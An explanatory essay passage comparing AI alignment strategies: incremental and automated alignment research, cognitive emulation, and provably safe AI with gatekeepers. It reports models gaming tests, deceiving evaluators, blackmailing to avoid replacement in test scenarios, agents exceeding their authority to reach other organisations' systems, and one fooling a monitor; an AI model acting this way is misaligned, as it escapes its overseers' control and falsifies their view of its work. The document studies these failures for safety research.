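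Karnofsky compared society's likely response to a mosquito net full of holes, which may still protect the person under it. The weakness of this argument is that an intelligent adversary would look for the holes. He admitted that his estimate rests on a story he could imagine, and he offered it mainly as a reason not to be certain of failure. But the break-even requires only that much doubt, since under the illustrative figures, someone who accepts even a 10% chance that luck and ordinary effort could be enough should prefer incremental work.

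The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also thinks effort makes a large difference. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites his view that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

### What incremental work had achieved by 2026

Karnofsky hoped companies would train AI mostly by having it predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. He thought this would improve the outlook. Companies instead greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In early 2025, several of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or deceived evaluators, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent their own replacement.

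In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls being nervous enough about this to write a memo at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His worry then eased. Scores on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result, improved greatly between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated one serious class of failure. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that alignment is improving too slowly to match the rising stakes.

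Later in 2026, AI systems began to do some of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time. The agents saw their scores on several safety tests and could continue for up to 48 hours.

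The agents reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. In every case, their top method also improved performance on a test they had never seen. The methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the treated models did better than the untreated ones in nearly all the automated audits.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours designing a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. After about six hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, against 20% for the humans. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result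 was the best of about 150 attempts.

Another trial came closer to the case that worries pessimists, in which a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours that version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were almost equally capable, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

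In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a laboratory version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The agents again outperformed human researchers.

These results are substantial for incremental work, which they make faster and cheaper. However, Chen and colleagues studied only failures that existing tests can measure. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they say their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

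### Whether the fixes will carry over

Pessimists can accept all of these results and remain pessimistic. Soares expects the "sharp left turn" to break many of the safeguards that worked before it. A model 4.7 times the size of a small one is still well within the range that people can test and understand.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, makes a more moderate version of this case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He uses a scale on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, reaching the Moon or settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he puts alignment near the steam-engine end and expects them to succeed. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that this is poor evidence against alignment being as hard as reaching the Moon.

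His reason is that the difficult conditions have not yet arrived. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned models found so far have also been easy to catch, because they wrote down their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as the head of a company does, because that would reward gathering resources and power. Developers had done little of this training when he wrote.

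Leike largely agrees about the present. He says researchers are still working in "easy mode", and that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks without clear answers but made little progress. He plans to build an AI that is as good at alignment research as his team, and more trustworthy, and let it solve the harder problem. The pessimists object that people would first have to align that AI. Leike answers that his team could check its work, because the work would be at a human level and in their own field. One of his readers replied that copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human science relies on different groups catching one another's errors.

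The recent successes should move a pessimist only to the extent that they were more likely in an easy world than in a hard one. Someone who is 99% sure that alignment is hard would drop to the 98% break-even point if the successes were about twice as likely in the easy world. If Hubinger is right, they were closer to equally likely in both, because developers could fix the faults they can see in either world. That would also make it difficult to test whether alignment is hard before the dangerous systems exist.

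### Agents that exceeded their authority

The incidents of 2026 are evidence about how models behave outside developers' tests. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first thought the models had believed the instructions. After closer investigation, it concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

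Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. This weakens the other evidence of progress, because Leike relies heavily on automated audits and Chen and colleagues used them as a final test. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August. When the company tested a new monitor on the transcripts, the model's own reasoning led the monitor to classify the most serious incident as harmless.

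Defenders of incremental work can cite Anthropic's later findings. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had helped. It also considers the faults to be more severe cases of known problems. No model pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done.

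The OpenAI incidents fit this reassuring account less well because many agents acted together. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe groups that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks the incidents closely resemble an attempted takeover. An introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), summarises his view that the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not treat humans as obstacles. He also warns that punishing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed remedies.

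Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, so he is much less pessimistic than those who think takeover is nearly certain. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, another researcher does as much good on the backup as on incremental work only if the backup work raises the chance of success in the hard case by as many percentage points as incremental work would in the easy case. That is plausible if thousands of people already do incremental work and very few have the skills to develop the backup.

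Hubinger would direct more empirical work at the hard world. He wants researchers to deliberately create misaligned models and use them to study the effects of long-term goals before those effects appear in ordinary products. Researchers could then test whether tools for inspecting a model's internal workings can detect faults that don't show in its behaviour. In the illustrative calculation, such work would need to add only 0.2 points in the hard world to match the long shot, but it would add almost nothing if MIRI is right about the "first critical try".

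## Cognitive emulation: AI built to reason in human steps

Leike and Hubinger expect companies to keep training large networks, which researchers then study for faults. Conjecture proposed building AI differently, so that developers would know a system's limits before running it. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in late 2021 and raised about $10 million from venture capitalists. In February 2023, Conjecture made cognitive emulation, or "CoEm", its main safety proposal.

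### What Conjecture rejected

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls computation "Magic" when it works well but nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning fits this description. Developers can make a large network more capable by giving it more data and computing power, without understanding it any better. Statistical laws predict how much better a larger network will do at its training task, but not which new abilities it will gain. People were still finding new abilities in OpenAI's language model GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture feared that a future system could likewise become dangerous without anyone noticing.

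### What it wanted to build

Conjecture wanted systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". These systems would reproduce the steps of human thought, whereas whole brain emulation would reproduce the neurons of a particular brain. A step could run on ordinary code or on a neural network, as long as its output matched what a person's reasoning would produce and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background.

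Some Magic would remain, but developers would record where it was and why they needed it. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. A programmer who needs to bypass that protection marks the code "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a page for prospective users, describes libraries of small routines that each do one human-level task. Developers would use language models sparingly and train them for specific jobs. A person would supervise, and the company would avoid autonomous agents.

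### Why limits came before alignment

Conjecture aimed for "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", because it thought that limiting a system's abilities was far simpler than fully aligning it. It did not claim that these systems would have good values. People also have long experience of managing one another, and laws and regulations work tolerably well on humans partly because no human is vastly more capable than the rest. Conjecture therefore proposed as a test that cognitive emulations should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves.

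The bounded systems would then speed up research on aligning superintelligence. If this worked, it would answer two of the pessimists' objections. Training would not have to instil exactly the right goals, because the systems would be too limited to do enormous harm with the wrong ones. Developers could also survive some mistakes before MIRI's "first critical try". Conjecture accepted that a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster.

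### One task in two designs

Suppose a county has inspection reports on 40 bridges and enough money to repair five. With the usual design, an official gives all the reports to one large model, which returns a ranking and an explanation. The explanation may be convincing, but it is more text from the same model and may not describe how the model reached its ranking. To check the ranking properly, an engineer would have to redo much of the work.

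A cognitive emulation might divide the task like this:

| Step | What does the work | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Copy measurements from the reports | A small language model | Each figure against the sentence it came from |
| Estimate the load each bridge can bear | An ordinary program | The engineering formula and the arithmetic |
| Rank the bridges by danger and traffic | An ordinary program | The weight given to each factor |
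| Draft a memo for the county | A language model that sees only the ranking | The memo against the ranking |

Suppose one report mentions a 12 mm crack that workers have since repaired, and the first component records it as a current crack. The bridge then rises to second place in the ranking. An engineer who finds this odd can trace the ranking back to the crack, read the original sentence, correct one figure and run the rest again.

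*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) identifies three times when a person can step in. In the bridge example, the engineer could approve the formula and weights before the program ran, have it pause when a measurement looked implausible, and examine the record afterwards.

### Human reasoning can be opaque too

The bridge task suits this design because engineers already know how to write most of it down, but much expert judgement is harder to put into words. A commenter on the 2023 proposal, a moderately good chess player, said that he looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on intuition about which moves look promising. He built that intuition through puzzles and games and can't explain it to others. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with search, seemed to him to play the way he does.

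A machine could therefore be good at chess for the same reasons a human is without anyone being able to follow its reasoning. Conjecture acknowledged that much human intuition is also Magic. For tasks where people rely on such intuition, developers must either leave it out, which probably makes the system less capable, or reproduce it with a network they can't read.

The language models inside the components pose the same problem. Leahy and Alfour concede that nobody can know everything a pretrained model contains and that reverse engineering one seems hopeless. They speculatively propose an "Empty Language Model", which would first learn patterns without facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and watch what the model inferred from each. Conjecture could not afford to build one, so it worked on controlling what existing models learn from further training.

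An opaque component may still be acceptable if it can do very little. The first bridge component can only enter figures in a table, so its worst mistake is a wrong figure. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a critical but interested reply, suggests a coordinating model that has never been trained on computer code. It would have to ask a person or a specialised model, in plain English, to write any software it needed. People could inspect these requests, but the arrangement limits the coordinator only as long as it has no other way to get software.

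### Whether limited parts make a limited system

Another commenter objected that dividing a system into components doesn't by itself make it understandable or controllable. Developers would have to show that each design is understandable and controllable.

Leahy and Alfour's own examples support the objection. One is Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs, each of which can use earlier ones. People can read every program, and the model acts in the game only through them. But the collection soon became untidy. Early programs did sensible tasks, such as making a chest, while later ones had names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour say that a similar system with free use of a computer would by default have no limit on what it could learn or do. They hope that measures of complexity and better programming tools would keep such a system manageable.

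Their other example is a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database software, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. Engineers run millions of tests whenever they change it. Leahy and Alfour use the story to argue that AI development is even worse, because a neural network has no code to read. However, Oracle's engineers can read every line and still cannot predict what the whole program will do. Conjecture's main promise was that people could predict the system's limits in advance. Readable parts make faults easier to trace, but they don't guarantee such predictions.

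The limits might also be easy to remove. Leahy discussed the proposal in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The critical reply quotes him as saying he expected that "changing variables" could easily make a cognitive emulation superhuman, and that this would be fatal. The safety he wanted depended on a responsible user following an exact protocol. If he is right, anyone who stole or copied the system could remove its main protection, and a commercial rival would have a reason to do so.

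### An older objection to copying people

Christiano had already examined a simpler way to make AI safe by having it imitate people. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, he considers an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. This is appealing because the AI should never do anything the user wouldn't do. It would not, for example, plot to take over the world unless the user would. He thinks the idea can survive the objection that people are bad at some tasks, because the AI could imitate a person who already has help from another AI.

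He considers a different problem much more serious. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The most useful robot would stack the blocks slowly every time, but it would never match the person's behaviour, because the person never stacks them slowly. A robot that always knocks them over would match it 5% of the time.

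The useless robot also scores better on other measures of similarity. A judge trying to tell robot from human would immediately identify a robot that stacked slowly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, is about 4.3 bits for the robot that always fails. It is infinite for a robot with any chance of stacking slowly, because the person never does so.

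An AI that cannot copy a person exactly has to approximate, and its behaviour depends on how it does so. It is no longer guaranteed to do only what the person would do. The best answer Christiano had was to make the system maximise a score, such as a rater's judgement of how well it carried out the intended behaviour. He acknowledged that this could bring back the usual problems of maximisation.

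The objection applies only partly, because Conjecture planned to reproduce human reasoning as well as outward behaviour. A supervisor would quickly notice a component that always failed. But a component that can't perform a step as a person does will perform it some other way, and its resemblance to a person on other steps doesn't show that it handles that step like one.

### Being useful, safe and early enough

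Several commenters asked what Conjecture would do with a human-level system if it built one. One pointed out that a single emulation working at human speed would offer little that an employer couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do a million years of human work each year, but the commenter thought this would be an entirely different system and the alignment problem would still be unsolved.

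Speed also makes the checks less useful. If a system did a person's full day of reasoning in one minute, reading the record could take hours. People could check only a sample or rely on other AI systems, which they would then have to trust.

Conjecture admitted that its path to AGI would be slower. It compared the mainstream approach to AlphaZero and its own to Deep Blue, an earlier chess computer that needed far more specialised human work and was much weaker. One commenter thought cognitive emulation resembled the AI research that failed before large neural networks succeeded. He expected some other system to be the first that could help with alignment, and a dangerous one to follow before Conjecture caught up. Another estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years and that dangerous AI was less than five years away, though he was partly thinking of systems modelled on the brain's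 circuitry, which Conjecture had not proposed.

By 2026, ordinary Claude models in Chen and colleagues' trials were already doing some of the alignment research that Conjecture had intended for its bounded systems. A slower system that people could trust might still be worth having, because the Claude models sometimes cheated, but it would no longer be needed just to automate the research.

Leahy and Alfour's answer to the competition is political. In their roadmap, they assume that humanity chooses not to go straight for superintelligence. Cognitive emulation would then be a way to use the time a halt would provide, so its chance of mattering depends heavily on how likely a halt is.

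### A bet that outsiders could not examine

Conjecture withheld most technical details because it feared helping companies racing to build powerful AI. Readers asked for one concrete experiment that would belong to the agenda. One wrote that the proposal sounded like a wish, because knowing how to build humanlike systems without Magic would solve most of the alignment problem. The critical reply added that a secret, locked-down system would look to outsiders much like any other black box, so the public would have to trust that it was safe.

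Another commenter said the announcement had massively reduced his expectations of Conjecture. He argued that a small organisation usually contributes tools that others can use, as Conjecture had with its earlier work on understanding how language models work internally. He thought cognitive emulation was so separate from other research that it would matter only if the company were extraordinarily successful. Someone else replied that this was a point in its favour. Since nobody knew how to solve alignment, he valued proposals that were unusual and not obviously bad. He also liked research that would turn out either mediocre or extraordinary, because most people neglect such work.

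The second commenter's preference makes sense under the threshold model only if the project has a real chance of extraordinary success. Secrecy also made the first commenter's complaint more serious, because other researchers could not build on a partial result they never saw.

Conjecture appears never to have published a test of its central safety claim. The original proposal, the page for users and the roadmap report none. The company could have run a useful test without revealing the whole design by building a small system, stating in advance which tasks it could not do, and inviting outsiders to try to make it do them.

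### From safety proposal to software tools

The December 2024 roadmap presented AI safety largely as a problem of good software engineering. Its first product was Tactics, a platform for writing short programs that call language models. Conjecture had also designed a programming language for them, which Leahy and Alfour described as an early proof of concept. Later stages would combine many small programs and teach models new facts in a controlled way. Cognitive emulation was the fifth and last stage. Leahy and Alfour said they had done a fair amount of work on it, but they again postponed explaining what human cognition is and how they would reproduce it.

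In April 2025, the newest articles on Conjecture's home page were the roadmap and two tutorials on building games with Tactics, all from December 2024. In August 2026, the page for users was still online and described cognitive emulation in the present tense. It is unclear whether anyone at the company was still developing the approach.

Leahy stepped down as chief executive in 2026 and became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. CEOInterviews' *Connor Leahy* reports that ControlAI campaigns for international bans on developing such systems. Like MIRI's leaders, he had moved from a technical bet to a political one. His move is weak evidence about whether cognitive emulation could work, because his roadmap for it already depended on the kind of restraint he was now campaigning for.

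## Provable safety: AI systems with mathematical guarantees

Supporters of provable safety hope to use mathematical proof to establish a system's limits before anyone runs it. Conjecture had the same goal, but building a system from readable parts could not establish those limits. In the provable safety approach, the AI could stay as opaque as today's large networks, because a separate program would check its proposed actions against a formal description of what is safe.

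Provable safety appeals to people who expect alignment to fail because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, and a few hundred lines of code can check one. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they did not trust, and would not need an aligned AI to help them with alignment. They would also have the proof before the system acted, which matters if they get only one "first critical try".

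### The three parts of the design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of the design. Its 17 authors, who include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with early bridge-building, when about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

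Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Each part can be weak or strong:

| Part | Weak version | Strongest version | In the grid example below |
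|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical law | Ranges and failure rates that engineers can audit |
| Safety specification | The general impressions of human judges | A complete encoding of everything people want | One hand-written limit on the chance of a shortfall |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read | A calculated upper limit on that chance |

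Dalrymple and colleagues do not think every system needs the strongest version of each part, but for a strong guarantee they want a verifier that at least reports how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

### A power grid with a gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to build AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. The Next Web (2024) reported that balancing an electricity grid was one early suggestion for a demonstration. The example here is invented and far simpler than a real grid.

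Suppose an AI controller decides every half hour which power stations should run. Ten large stations supply 0.6 gigawatts (GW) each, and many small ones supply the rest. The controller is a neural network that nobody understands. Its operators want it to save fuel without causing blackouts.

The world model contains three assumptions about the next half hour. Demand will be between 9.7 and 10.3 GW, with no probabilities assigned to values within that range. Each large station has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The small stations will not fail. The specification requires the chance of supply falling short of demand to be below one in a million.

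The controller proposes to switch off some small stations, leaving 10.8 GW of supply. The verifier finds that losing one of the ten large stations would cut this to 10.2 GW, too little to meet demand at the top of its range. The chance of losing at least one of the ten is about 1 in 1,000, so the plan fails the specification by a wide margin.

Every instruction has to pass through a gatekeeper, which forwards only what the verifier has approved. It blocks this plan and returns the reason. The controller then proposes to keep 11 GW running. The grid could then lose any one large station and still have 10.4 GW, so a shortfall would require at least two failures. There are 45 pairs of large stations, and each pair has a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together. The total chance of a shortfall is therefore below 1 in 2 million, and the gatekeeper forwards the new plan.

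The gatekeeper also has to detect when the model is wrong. If demand reaches 10.4 GW, it is outside the range assumed during verification, and the approval no longer applies. Operators can't just switch off the controller of a working grid, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Here, the backup might run every available station until demand returned to the expected range. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, because safety is easier to verify over a short period than indefinitely.

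On a real grid, voltages and frequencies change continuously and the network reacts to them, so a direct proof may be out of reach. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, proposes using certificates instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, V, which assigns a number to each state of the grid. The number is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If

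V(next state) < V(present state)

for every other state in some region, then, under mild technical conditions, the grid will return to the desired state from anywhere in that region. Nobody has to trace every possible future, because it is enough to check a single step from each state. An AI can do the hard work of searching for V, while a small, trusted program checks the result.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger programme

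A gatekeeper restrains only the people who choose to use it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build the restraint into the world's hardware. Both later co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, but their own programme is much more ambitious. They call it the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI, whereas the 2024 paper allows for other routes and recommends funding a range of methods, including ordinary testing.

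In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, powerful software would carry a proof that it met certain rules, and chips would not run any software without one. The law would require all suppliers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this restriction. Dalrymple and colleagues would accept any kind of AI subject to their safety checks, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful knowledge, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code that came with a proof.

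They describe a terrorist group that tries to spread an engineered virus. Under their rules, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, a DNA synthesis machine would not make it, and drones would not take off to spread it. Even someone with a stolen or freely available AI model would have nowhere to run it.

This closes the gap that a voluntary gatekeeper leaves open, but governments would have to agree on the rules and apply them to every maker of advanced chips. The scheme therefore needs at least as much political cooperation as the halt that MIRI campaigns for. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. They admit that the record so far is poor. For 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American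 nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of whatever follows logically from a set of axioms in first-order logic. One defender of the programme argued that it guarantees a proof of any safety property a system has, but the theorem puts no limit on the proof's length and doesn't establish whether the axioms correctly describe a particular machine.

### A proof about the model

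Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that gap between axioms and physical machines. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that bugs would not cause the landing software to fail. They proved nothing about the physical landing, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

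The grid example has the same weakness. It assumes that stations fail independently, but a storm or a cyberattack could stop several at once. If the failure of one large station had even a 1% chance of taking down another, the risk of a double failure would be about 1 in 100,000, ten times the permitted limit. The verifier's calculation would still be correct, but operators who relied on it would underestimate the risk.

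Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a plan is certainly safe according to the model, and the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, then the plan has at least a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of being safe in reality. For a grid managed in half-hour steps, a year has 17,520 steps, so an ε of 1 in 100,000 gives at least an 84% chance of a safe year. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guarantee drops to 17%. The formula is useful only if someone can justify the value of ε, which requires evidence about the world.

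They also say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a fair answer to part of Dickson's case, because an engineer who reads a written assumption such as "independently of the others" can object to it. A controller that has passed a thousand tests may depend on the same assumption without anyone noticing.

Their other reply is weaker. They argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to limit the harm from everything it lets through.

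Critics and defenders also disagree about how much the approach promises. Dickson says its advocates mostly expect proofs that complex systems will never fail. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, answered that the 2024 paper proposes a measurable limit on risk and does not depend on a failure rate of zero. That is accurate, though the paper's stronger options include proofs of zero risk relative to the model. For Dickson, the limit would still have to be low enough to be useful. He points out that it would be little comfort to know that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time.

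How hard it is to prove DNA synthesis safe depends on the exact claim. Dickson says that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A reader objected that this was a straw man, because the 2024 paper suggests machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That task is much easier, since the machine could check each order against a list. Dickson's objection is weak against that proposal, but strong against another in the same paper, for an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use was below a set limit.

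He also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that proofs would help distrustful rivals cooperate, as inspections have done for nuclear treaties. By 2026, Ammann had listed this problem among the programme's open challenges, writing that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system".

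### Writing down what counts as harm

A specification can also leave out something important. The grid controller could prevent a shortfall by cutting off a district with a hospital. This would satisfy the rule about supply and demand, because demand would fall. The operators could add a rule about hospitals, and then one about people who rely on medical equipment at home, but they would have to think of each case before the controller found it.

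Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm may work in normal conditions but fail when a capable AI tries hard to satisfy it. Researchers could try to learn the definition from human choices, but however many choices they collect, many different definitions will usually fit.

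Proponents of provable safety have a good answer, for some machines, to the objection that formal specifications are too hard to write. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit one. The rule applies to the whole car, so its vision system doesn't need a perfect definition of its own. Proponents also say that most other approaches need a formal statement of what an AI should aim for, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. This is less convincing, because a company that trains a chatbot on people's ratings can reduce harmful answers without ever defining harm. The company can do this because it isn't offering a guarantee, whereas a proof can only show that a system meets its specification.

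### Tasks with no clear boundary

The approach is least developed for open-ended work such as alignment research, which is what the pessimists want help with. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This works for electricity demand, where people can do whatever they like as long as the total stays between 9.7 and 10.3 GW, but it works badly for conversation. Almost any message could lead some reader to do something harmful, so a verifier that considered every possible reaction would have to block nearly everything.

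Ammann defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing that it was meant for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to directly because they could learn to exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound approximation of human psychology. If the answer was to use such systems only for tasks that people could formally verify, the commenter asked how much economically valuable work those tasks covered.

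Another comment said it was "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind were feasible. It added that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. The second objection fails because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do, and the monitor checks those assumptions.

Competition makes the narrow scope a bigger problem. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified tools and software, but he denies that this can replace work on AI safety. He also thinks a plan to build such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the cost would fall over time, because later systems could reuse the same specifications and methods. This may be true of grid controllers, which resemble one another, but it would not help a company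 whose customers want one system that can do any office job.

### What machine-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs of program correctness were rare because they took so much work to write. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, took enormous effort. In a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But the work grew quickly with the size of the program, so few others had the resources to do it.

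AI is removing this obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2020 an OpenAI system automatically proved 56.5% of the theorems in MetaMath, a large collection, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% two years later. Papers in Ammann's reading list describe AI that proves Olympiad-level mathematics in formal language. AI also writes far more code that needs checking. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit by itself, which would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

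Making proofs easier to produce helps most when people already know what they want to prove. For example, it is fairly easy to state that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but much harder to prove this about a real system. Dickson expected AI to help with such proofs, but doubted that it would soon do much for the earlier steps of modelling the world and specifying what is safe. Experts have already put millions of hours into those steps.

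Ammann's own account supports part of this. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. An AI could prove the limit on shortfalls in seconds, and the operators could still be unaware that storms can stop two stations at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with the specification, by criticising a proposed version or finding cases in which two versions give different verdicts. But although a proof checker can reject a false proof from a hostile AI, it can't detect a rule that the AI deliberately left out of the specification. Proofs are appealing because people don't have to trust the AI that wrote them, and this advantage shrinks as an untrusted system contributes more to the specification.

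### ARIA's £59 million attempt

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was meant to put the design into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) first set out the plan in February 2024, and Dalrymple became the programme's director. The work began in mid-2024 with £59 million of backing and will finish at the end of 2027. One part would build mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results in industries such as energy and medicine.

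Beyond making grids safer, Dalrymple hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. ARIA also considered joint funding and working groups with other countries.

For the training work, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation with high standards of governance and security. It paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for full applications. Eight weeks after the deadline, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to invest in specialised ones. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

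ARIA dropped the specialised systems before anyone had built them, because ordinary models were becoming good enough to use the tools. The decision is therefore little evidence about whether a gatekeeper would work. It does show that a research plan can go out of date quickly when it depends on a forecast of AI progress, since ARIA abandoned the largest single grant in its plan less than two years after publishing the plan.

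ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for applications, which would have tested the approach on physical systems such as grids, but it let the existing projects finish. Nine teams had received funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

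The planners had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not be openly available, in which case access through a gatekeeper would be much safer than an ordinary chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that rapid progress has falsified this hypothesis, which weakens the original bet. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Even a perfectly verified grid controller would not restrain an unverified AI elsewhere, so without wide adoption the project could succeed technically and barely change the odds of survival.

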